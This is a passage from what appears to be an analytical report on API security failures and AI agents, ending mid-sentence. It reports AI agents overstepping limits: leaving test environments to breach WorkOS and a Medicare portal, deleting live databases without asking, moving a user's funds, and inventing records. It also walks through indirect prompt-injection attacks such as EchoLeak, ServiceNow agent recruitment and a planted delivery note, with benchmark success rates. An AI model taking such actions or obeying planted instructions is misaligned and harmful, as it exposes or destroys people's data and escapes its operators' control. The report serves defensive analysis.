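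Padilla's audit of the servers led to 68 vulnerability reports, each of which Padilla checked by hand. The published ones describe flaws that would be familiar to anyone who tests web software. One document-search server put the caller's search text directly into a database command, so a specially written search returned far more than it should have. Another server would fetch any web address a caller gave it, apparently including an internal one where machines in Amazon's cloud collect their credentials. The request to that address took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server tried to connect. Padilla didn't retrieve any credentials, so it is uncertain whether an attacker could have.

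Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that, judging by their names and descriptions, run commands on the server's own computer and require no authentication. Leaving one of these tools open may let a stranger take over the machine, whereas the online shop's open orders endpoint exposes only its orders.

### Whose authorization is the server using?

Researchers usually have to read a server's code to learn how it treats a caller who is already connected. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of 6,137 MCP servers for a problem it calls caller identity confusion.

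Suppose Tom connects to the shop's order system through an MCP server, which stores his authorization. Another program then calls the same server. If the server doesn't check who is calling, it will fetch orders for that program using Tom's authorization. As with a shared API key, the order system can't tell the callers apart.

The researchers' software traced the code path from each tool call to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for a check on the caller along the way. In some cases it also ran the server to see whether the call succeeded. In 2,846 servers (46.4%), authorization was missing, or the server stored it and reused it for later calls.

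The harm depends on who can reach the server. On a laptop with one user, reusing Tom's authorization may not matter unless another program there is malicious. On a server that a whole department shares, it would give everyone Tom's access. The 46.4% figure doesn't separate these situations. Huang and colleagues also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely, so the problem isn't limited to abandoned hobby projects.

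Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for suspicious patterns, such as a line that turns authentication off. The search flagged 9.57% of the servers as open to the network without authentication. Kraishan checked 42 of these alerts by hand and judged 30 correct. Scaling by that share lowers the estimate to 6.83%.

This is far below Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%, partly because many servers in the registry run on the user's own device and aren't meant to be online. A search for suspicious lines can also miss a server with no authentication check, since there may be no line to find.

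Both studies depend on having the servers' code. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers then in the registry (16%) offered a remote address but no software package or link to their code. These probably include many commercial services, which companies may be especially likely to connect to their agents.

### Registered servers that change

Kraishan mainly studied how servers change after they enter the registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the name and other identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

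Most of these servers had only reworded their descriptions. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registered name. The share must be higher among servers that could have done this, because only about 36% of the version records list a remote address. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves were malicious, and most were probably routine changes of hosting company. However, MCP has no way of notifying companies that already use a server that it has moved, so their agents may start sending data to a host that nobody at the company has reviewed.

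Changes to the tools themselves are even harder to notice, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. If the shop approved a server whose only tool looks up parcels, and the developer later added a tool that issues refunds, the registry wouldn't show the change.

An inventory therefore has to include the server's address and the tool definitions the shop approved, as well as the server's name. The shop would need to compare these records with what the server offers each time an agent connects. A yearly review would be too slow, because among servers that changed at all, at least half did so on the day they were first published.

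Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. The changes may not cause the flaws, since hurried development could explain both, but they are a warning sign that a company can see without reading the code. Popularity is a poorer guide, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between security findings and the number of stars developers had given a project.

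### McKinsey's Lilli

The clearest enterprise cases involve AI products that companies built or bought, and the failures were in the APIs around the model. These cases don't appear to involve MCP.

Lilli is an AI assistant that employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use to search its documents and analyse information. According to *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, a post by the security startup CodeWall, the documentation for Lilli's API was public and listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require authentication. One of the 22 saved users' searches and inserted field names from the request directly into a database command. In February 2026 CodeWall used this flaw to get into the database, which it says held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. It also says that a missing object-level check let it read individual employees' search histories.

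As at Authy, the starting point was an endpoint that required no credential. The difference was that the database also contained Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that govern the model's behavior. CodeWall says it could have changed data as well as read it, so an attacker could have altered the advice Lilli gave consultants without editing the program's code.

McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data or confidential client information. In its statement, McKinsey neither confirmed nor disputed CodeWall's figures. Both accounts can be true, because CodeWall mostly describes what it could have reached, and employees' search histories may not count as client data. But D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli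 Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact requests it sent, so outsiders can't verify the full extent of the exposure.

### ServiceNow's AI agents

ServiceNow sells software for companies' internal services, such as IT support, and employees can reach its assistant from chat programs like Slack. AppOmni, the security company that discovered the flaw, reports that an outside program had to present a secret to connect to ServiceNow's AI agents, but every customer had the same one. ServiceNow then accepted an email address as proof of the employee's identity. Someone who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could act as that administrator without a password or MFA.

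AppOmni considered this flaw relatively low-risk by itself, because an impostor could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. It became serious because ServiceNow also supplied an example AI agent that could create records in any part of the system. An impostor could instruct that agent to create a new account and make it an administrator. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but the impostor could send the confirmation too. The case combined weak authentication with over-permissive access.

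AppOmni also found that any active agent could be run this way, even if the customer had never made it available in any chat. That could have included a powerful agent that nobody at the company had decided to use.

ServiceNow's entry in the public vulnerability database, *CVE-2025-12420* (CVE Program, 2026), confirms that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. It rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as "execution with unnecessary privileges". ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts in October 2025, within about a week of AppOmni's report, and removed the example agent. In January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

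### McHire's chatbot

Most McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, where a chatbot made by Paradox.ai collects applicants' details. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe how they tested McHire in June 2025. They first tried prompt injection on the chatbot, but it seemed limited to set responses. They then found a sign-in page for Paradox.ai's staff and got in with "123456" as both the username and the password.

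The account belonged to a test restaurant. While viewing an application they had sent to it themselves, the researchers noticed that the API identified each chat by a number. When they lowered the number, the API returned another applicant's name and contact details. It also returned a token for signing in as that applicant, which a restaurant would hardly need. As at First American, the numbers were consecutive and there was no object-level check. The API also lacked a field-level check to withhold the token.

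The researchers say they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. They don't explain the figure, but their test application was numbered about 64 million, so the figure may just be the number of records. Paradox says in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records contained no personal information. Of the seven records the researchers downloaded to confirm the flaw, five included personal details.

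Paradox also says that nobody had logged into the test account since 2019 and that the company should have closed it. Paradox had since tightened its password rules but never applied them to this account, and its penetration tests had missed the API flaw. The attack on Klue also began with a test credential that the supplier had forgotten.

### What the studies did not look for

Missing authentication is the best-documented failure, partly because it is the easiest to find from outside. A researcher only has to call a server without a credential and see whether the request succeeds.

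Testing for a missing object-level check takes two accounts and, for an outside researcher, usually the owner's permission. None of the studies of MCP servers ran this test. Zhou and colleagues tested how users log in, and Kraishan's search for suspicious patterns had no category for object-level checks. Huang and colleagues came closest by testing whether a server distinguishes between callers, but an object-level check must also confirm that the caller is allowed to access the requested record. A server may know that Tom is calling and still give him orders from another region. This flaw ranks first on the OWASP list and appeared at McHire and, by CodeWall's account, McKinsey, so it is probably missing from the MCP figures because the studies didn't test for it, not because it is rare.

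Over-permissive access is nearly as hard to count. Kraishan's corrected estimate is that 0.21% of servers request or grant themselves overly broad access, but only 10 of the 42 alerts checked by hand were correct. More importantly, much of this excess access never appears in a server's code because it depends on the token a company gives the server. The IFTTT study's method should also work for agents if companies let researchers compare their tokens with the tools their agents actually use.

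Forgotten servers are the hardest to identify from outside because a scan can't show whether a running server still has an owner. More than half of the addresses in Sohail's sample were unreachable, which shows that directories are out of date, but the dangerous servers are the ones still running without an owner. Padilla found that 42% of the servers confirmed on 21 July had disappeared three days later, but only nine of the 41 with the most serious ratings had gone. Some of those that remained may be in regular use, and others may have been forgotten.

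## What happens when an AI agent finds a weak API?

In October 2026 an AI agent found an internal sales tool that the software company WorkOS had left open to the internet. The agent signed in with a predictable credential and copied customer records in bulk. The security researcher running the agent said that it should never have left its test environment and that nobody had directed it at WorkOS.

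The main account is WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), which explains the company's own failings in unusual detail. WorkOS sells software that other companies' developers use for logins, MFA and authorization, including a product that secures MCP servers. The agent got in through the API of a tool that WorkOS's sales and customer-facing teams used to look up accounts, not through any of the products it sells. The tool combined data from the company's customer database with data from its support and messaging systems, so a caller who got into its API could read data from all of them.

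| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October | The agent first gets into the tool's API |
| 30 October | The agent copies records in bulk; WorkOS notices and takes the tool off the internet |
| 30–31 October | WorkOS removes the weak credential, replaces those of connected services and blocks internet access to all its internally developed tools |
| 2 November | WorkOS publishes a first notice and starts informing customers |
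| 3–5 November | The researcher comes forward and hands over technical evidence |
| 6 November | WorkOS publishes the cause |

The records held customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, along with their account histories and details of how they used WorkOS's products. They also included summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. The first notice, WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), warned that such details can make a fraudulent request look legitimate, for example by mentioning a real colleague or support conversation. WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached its products or the data customers keep in them. It hasn't said how many customers or records were involved.

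An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs, so there is good evidence that this agent was responsible. The claim that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody rests on the researcher's word.

### The four gaps at WorkOS

WorkOS names exposure to the internet as the first gap. Only employees needed the tool, but overly loose access settings made its API public.

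The second gap was the credential. Developers often run a copy of a tool on their own laptops and give it a simple fixed credential to avoid signing in properly. This does little harm on a laptop that nobody else can reach, but at WorkOS the live tool accepted the same credential, and nothing in the release process prevented that. The failure resembles the "123456" password at McHire. A release test that only sends requests without a credential would probably have missed the WorkOS fault, because the API would have refused those requests. To find such a fault, a company also has to try its known development credentials on the live system.

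These gaps were more dangerous together because someone outside the company could both reach the tool and guess its credential. Closing either gap would probably have kept this agent out.

The other two gaps affected how much the agent could take. The API had no rate limit, so after signing in the agent could send requests as fast as the server would answer them. WorkOS also didn't notice the agent for five days, until an employee saw unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems. By then the agent had finished copying. WorkOS hasn't described what the agent did between 25 and 30 October. An alert on the first sign-in could have prevented the bulk copying, while a rate limit alone would only have slowed it.

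All four gaps were on an old platform that WorkOS was leaving. The company had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger basic controls, but had not yet moved this one. Employees still needed the tool, whereas Optus could have switched off its dormant subdomain without inconveniencing anyone. Listing the tool in an inventory, with an owner and a purpose, would not have made its API any less exposed.

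WorkOS could have reduced the risk without finishing the migration. On 31 October, a day after noticing the breach, it blocked access from the internet to every tool it had built for internal use. Some tools were still on the old platform then, so WorkOS could probably have done this earlier. The block also covered related tools, unlike the first repairs at Optus and GEICO.

Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) lists the work WorkOS was still doing in November: moving the last tools, adding controls to keep development credentials out of live systems, and setting up alerts for unusual access. WorkOS had also begun regularly testing its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the penetration testing tool the researcher had been using. A person sets a goal in ARTEX, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps.

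WorkOS sells authentication, and its developers clearly knew how to build a proper login, but they hadn't added one to an old tool that no customer saw. Companies with less expertise have such tools too, so a similar breach could happen to them.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a system that, unlike WorkOS's tool, was meant to be public. The system was a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) explains that anyone can download totals from the site anonymously.

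OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it submitted commands through the interface for public reports, and the server ran them without requiring an account or password.

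According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agent read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials, that it had deleted anything, or that it had kept a way back in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence of access to personal information, though *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) notes that investigations were still under way.

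The server should have let anonymous callers request a report and do nothing else. Requiring a login would have been the wrong fix because the statistics are meant to be public. The portal shows that an API with no secret data to publish can still expose the machine it runs on. OpenAI's description fits injection, which was already on OWASP's list in 2019.

Notification was slow at nearly every step:

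| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 35 hours |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 4 days |
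| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 4 days |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 5 days |

OpenAI accounts for most of the delay. It found the incident only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that this review followed a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Many news reports give a figure of 84 days because they count from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the agent got in.

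OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for security tips. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese called this way of notifying the government "unacceptable". Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, which is reasonable for routine reports of possible flaws but slow for news that someone has already been inside a server. The agency was also slow to follow up. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but according to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked for details on 22 September, twelve days later. The email alerted the agency nearly three months after the intrusion, so its own monitoring had apparently missed it.

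The incident affected more than the portal, and Bot Mutiny counts four government systems. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises because its models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

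### How fast agents work

Criminals and spies use agents deliberately, and their attacks provide the clearest figures on speed. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) collects findings from several security companies. Microsoft found attackers using ARTEX to search public code for leaked credentials and then using the ones that worked. In one case, an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. A person still steered the agents at the important decisions. In a third case, from September, a criminal's team of agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

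ARTEX's author published the code on 26 July 2026 for authorized security testing, and attackers were using it within weeks. After CrowdStrike linked it to a breach at a South Korean finance company in October, the author stopped publishing the code, but other people had already made more than 12,000 copies. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that two other software platforms disclosed breaches around the same time as WorkOS.

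Cathedral, a new security startup, used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under a programme that authorizes outside researchers to do so. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) relays Cathedral's claim that its agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into sales, personnel and IT systems through ordinary third-party software. According to Cathedral, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

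Anthropic confirms that the agents got into a limited set of these systems but says they never reached customer conversations, source code or its models' weights. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. That is much faster than the five days at WorkOS, though it isn't clear whether the alert came before the agents had read the data. Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing. Neither has named the suppliers or the flaws, so the case is better evidence of speed than of any particular API failure.

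These figures mostly measure the time from the start of an attack to the theft, not how long a weak API now stays on the internet before somebody finds it. WorkOS hasn't said when its tool became reachable. Optus's subdomain was exposed for more than two years before the attack. An agent would probably find such an address sooner today, because searching takes little effort and a program can do it continuously, but that is an inference. A better test would be to put decoy APIs online each year and record how soon a caller tries to exploit them.

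The evidence is firmer for leaked credentials, where Microsoft's five-minute case can be compared with how long organisations take to remove them. When Demir and colleagues warned organisations about their exposed credentials, half were still on the websites two weeks later. A token that expires after an hour would still have been valid throughout the five-minute theft, and any procedure that begins with an employee reading an email would have been too slow to stop it. Controls that act before anyone notices a problem, such as blocking key uploads or refusing unknown callers by default, therefore become more valuable as attacks get faster.

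### Calls that nobody intended

Other organisations besides WorkOS and Services Australia have received harmful requests from agents whose operators meant them no harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organisations during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, adds that one model got into a live database and another scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic began looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed its own.

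An AI agent can now break into a system simply because the system is relevant to someone's research question, or because the agent came across it. This weakens a common reason for postponing repairs. Companies with more faults than they can fix often rank systems by how likely someone is to attack them, and a portal of public health statistics would rank near the bottom. The agent that got into the portal was looking for information about medical spending, and the portal had some.

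The requests a server receives also don't reveal the intent behind them. WorkOS's first notice described the use of an "AI-assisted offensive security framework" and discussed the rise of attacks by agents. The company learned that the intrusion was an accident only when the researcher got in touch. By then it had taken every step a deliberate theft would have required, from replacing credentials to warning customers.

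The agent's operator may not know either. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare incident in its own records. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, whom Coker quotes, argues that if a leading AI company can't see its agent probing someone else's system as it happens, other companies should assume they can't without dedicated monitoring. As a security company, Manifold has a commercial interest in that argument, but OpenAI's delay supports it. An organisation with a weak API can't count on the operator to stop the agent or to report the incident promptly.

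Accidental intrusions are easier to investigate in one respect, because a cooperative operator can supply records the victim lacks. The researcher gave WorkOS the details and times of the agent's requests, and OpenAI offered Services Australia its evidence. First American had no such help and no web logs for most of its exposure, so it could never establish what outsiders had taken. Nobody has a reliable count of accidents or thefts, and the known cases may overrepresent accidents because operators who come forward make them easier to identify than thefts by people who stay silent.

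The OpenAI agent tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before the Medicare portal, but did not get the institute's non-public data. This is a rare example of a failed attempt. The agent and its task were the same in both cases, and public accounts don't explain what stopped it at the institute.

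## What can go wrong when every access check passes?

The agents that got into WorkOS's tool and the Medicare portal came from outside and found a weak API. A company's own agent can leak data even if the APIs it uses have no such weakness. It can have a valid credential, call only the endpoints it may use, open only the records it may read, and still leak customers' addresses to a stranger. Agents have also deleted live data that nobody wanted deleted, using credentials that allowed deletion.

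### A delivery note with instructions in it

Suppose Tom now handles orders from every region, so the online shop lets his agent read all orders and send email. A customer called Victor places a small order. In the delivery note he writes that whoever handles the order must first email the addresses of the ten latest customers to a courier, and he gives an email address of his own. He then complains that his parcel is late, and Tom asks the agent to deal with it. If the model follows the note, the agent makes three kinds of call:

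| Call | Why the server allows it |
|---|---|
| Read Victor's order | Support staff may read orders |
| Read ten other orders | Support staff may read every order |
| Send an email | Support staff may write to customers and couriers |

Every check passes, including the field-level check, because support staff need delivery addresses and are allowed to read them. In the log, the agent's activity looks routine, since it reads orders and sends email all day.

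The object-level check would have refused Victor if he had requested order 1003 himself, but he got the data by having the agent request it. Security specialists call the agent a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Ordinary software can also be a confused deputy. In the attack that Fett and colleagues found on FAPI, the budgeting app held a key that the attacker lacked and used it to fetch Maria's bank data for him.

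Victor's method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the agent will read. NIST also uses the term agent hijacking. It works because the model receives Tom's request, the tool descriptions and the delivery note as one continuous input. Databases had a similar problem with injected commands, which developers can reliably prevent by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable separation. The shop can label the note as data, but the label is more text for the model to interpret.

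Reco, a security vendor, reports a similar test. It planted a fake routing note in a sales record that an agent running Anthropic's Fable model would read. The agent's standing instructions were to treat such fields as data and never follow directions in them. It followed the note anyway and looked up another company's deals. This is a single failure chosen by a company that sells protection, so it shows only that telling an agent to treat fields as data can fail.

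An attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer Willison names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. He calls them the lethal trifecta. Tom's agent has all three. Each is reasonable for a support agent, and a different person at the shop may have approved each one.

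### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft an attack called EchoLeak, in which an outsider could extract this data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking a link. Willison explains that in the common form of this attack, the model puts the private data in a link's web address, and the attacker's server records it when the user clicks.

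Microsoft had already built defences against such attacks, but Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the email evaded a classifier meant to detect planted instructions and got around link redaction. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by June 2025, with no action needed from customers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that there was no evidence anyone had used it maliciously.

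According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Copilot is built to follow strict permission rules. Those rules determine which data it may use for a particular employee, and this employee was entitled to her own files. But nothing in the rules controlled whether a stranger's email could influence what Copilot did with those files. The people who found the exploit said that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

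### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

AppOmni found a related problem in ServiceNow's AI agents, separate from the shared secret that had let outsiders impersonate employees. An agent that can't complete a task alone can call on another agent in its team. ServiceNow turned this on by default and grouped agents into one team if a customer published them in the same place, often without the customer noticing.

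AppOmni set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and categorised them, while the other could read, create and update records. A test user who could create tickets but not read other people's planted instructions in his own ticket. When the administrator asked the first agent to handle that ticket, it called the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the test user's ticket, where he could read them.

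Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so recruiting the second agent gave the first more tools but no more authority. ServiceNow's access rules had correctly stopped the test user from opening the confidential ticket himself, and its protection against prompt injection was switched on. The data never left ServiceNow. A company that blocks its agents from sending email or opening web pages may therefore still have the third part of Willison's trifecta, because any record that an agent can write and an attacker can read is a way out for the data. In other tests, AppOmni got the agents to make an ordinary user an administrator.

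ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, agreed that the behavior "isn't a bug in the AI" and attributed it to default settings (The Hacker News, 2025). The fix is therefore up to each customer. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for such agents, recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool. It also recommends that customers put agents with different jobs in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets from strangers can't recruit one that edits records.

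### How often agents follow planted instructions

These cases show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one large public test, a competition supported by AI companies and the British and American governments' AI security institutes, and reported it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Each scenario had an ordinary task for the agent, a place where the contestant could plant text, and a harmful action to trigger. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the action and hid this from the user in its final answer.

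The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools, like Tom's (4.8%), than against coding agents (2.5%). Contestants had an easier task than a real outsider would, because they could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. But the rates also include every first try, which lowers them. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked at least once, the attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against the weakest model.

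Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, has since made a benchmark from such attacks. The September 2026 version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. In the results that Anthropic published, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic's report excluded models that contestants had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse.

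The result depends heavily on which attacks are used. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. In the September version, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure was 4.8%. The new attacks probably account for most of the rise.

Attackers who adapt to the target succeed even more often. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against Shade, an attacking program that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario, though few real attackers could practise on the exact scenario or try that many times unnoticed. It succeeded in 9.3% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, whereas attacks on the same model in the benchmark succeeded 1.0% of the time. When Anthropic switched on its detectors for planted instructions, Shade succeeded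 in 2.1% of attempts and at least once in 18 scenarios.

The Decoder also reported that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser had failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is a good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate of attacks could still be about 2%. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

An object-level check refuses Victor's request for order 1003 however often he sends it. A model may resist a planted note on one attempt and follow it on another, so repetition helps the attacker. Suppose a note works 0.1% of the time and Victor's friends put it in 1,000 orders. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

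The software around the model also matters. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, many of them older or small, on 40 computing tasks, with and without planted instructions. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of its attacked runs and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of them. Many users would therefore have received the result they asked for and had no reason to look further.

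On a subset of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, an explicit warning against planted instructions reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The researchers ran the models in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple existing agent program. When they repeated attacks that had worked there in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again. A company therefore can't judge its own risk from a model's score alone.

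### Damage without an attacker

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 one of its coding agents, Cursor running a Claude Opus model, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) relays press reports that the agent was supposed to be working in a test environment. It hit a credential problem and, without asking anyone, sent a delete request to PocketOS's hosting provider.

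An AI agent working on a job in a test environment sent a hosting company's API a request to delete live data, and the API accepted it. Rental businesses lost access to their reservations, payments and customer records. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup, so some recent data was permanently lost. The agent's access evidently included deleting live data, which the job did not require.

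Halamish and Tokarev describe other cases of this kind. While troubleshooting a problem at Amazon's cloud business, an AI coding agent decided to delete and recreate part of a live environment, which took down a cost-analysis service for about 13 hours. A Claude Code user reported that he asked it to close one cryptocurrency position, and that it also moved nearly all of his available balance, about 1,446 digital dollars, from one of his accounts to another.

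In these cases, each agent used the authority of the person it was working for to do something that person had not asked for. Nobody had planted instructions, so the agents were not confused deputies, and better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

### How Cyera chose its 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, collected many such incidents in their article. They began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system had done harm without an outside attacker.

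The article's incident counts are hard to reconcile. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, for a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to two categories, but the article doesn't say so. Elsewhere, it defines the 188 differently, as cases that involved live company systems. It also lists three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. These could be different events, but it seems at least as likely that they are one story retold in three places.

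The selection is also broad. It includes an exposed database of customer records from the retailer Sears' chatbot, which sounds more like the missing checks at McHire than damage by an agent. Several other examples are complaints that users posted on GitHub, where the user's own account may be the only evidence. The article doesn't say how often the human reviewers disagreed with the model that did the sorting.

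Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a steep rise from December. It plausibly links the rise to the spread of coding agents. But more agents, or more interest in reporting their mistakes, would produce the same increase even if each agent had become safer. Nobody can calculate the incident rate per agent without knowing how many were in use. Cyera argues that companies keep many incidents quiet, so the true number may be far higher, but this is also hard to check.

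The collection of incidents in Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is useful for its range. Deletion is the largest group, with 65 incidents, mostly caused by coding agents. Another 23 involve what Cyera calls silent integrity failure, such as an agent that invented records and passed them off as real. The paper belongs to a series written for the launch of Cyera's product for controlling agents. That commercial interest is a reason to doubt the totals, but less of a reason to doubt the cases that the press reported independently.

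### Is an agent just another API client?

Security specialists disagree about whether these failures need new controls. Some see an agent as a program that calls APIs, and say companies already know how to limit what a program may do. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that agents expose and speed up old weaknesses such as overprivileged accounts and forgotten keys. Companies give an agent broad access during a trial so that it runs smoothly, then never reduce it. Filtering the model's input can't make up for that. An agent that only has to read the details of support tickets shouldn't have permission to export customer records, so that an export fails even if a planted note leads the model to attempt one.

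The best argument for blaming the leak on overly coarse permissions is that a company can usually turn a purpose into a permission. Tom's agent is dealing with order 1002, so the shop could give it a token that opens only that order and let it write only to the customer who placed it. Victor's note would then always fail at the second call.

Those who disagree say that access checks look at one request at a time. The server decides from the caller, the operation and the record:

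`allow or refuse = rule(caller, operation, record)`

An access check's inputs don't include the reason for the request or the calls that came before it. Reading ten orders and emailing the delivery addresses is a leak if Victor arranged it, but routine work if Tom is sending a delivery list to a real courier. The requests may be identical except for the recipient's email address. The orders API and the email service may also belong to different companies, in which case neither has a record of the calls made to the other.

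Reviewing permissions one by one doesn't prevent harm from combinations of permitted actions, because the number of combinations grows so fast. An agent with 20 tools can make 8,000 different sequences of three calls, even before counting the different inputs to each tool. The agents companies most want also have broad access. An assistant that searches all of an employee's files is useful because it searches all of them. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem* says the resulting harm can look "entirely intentional and correct" from a technical standpoint. An Infosecurity Magazine contributor similarly predicts that the next breach may appear as a normal request from a valid identity with an approved token.

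Least privilege would have affected the documented cases in different ways:

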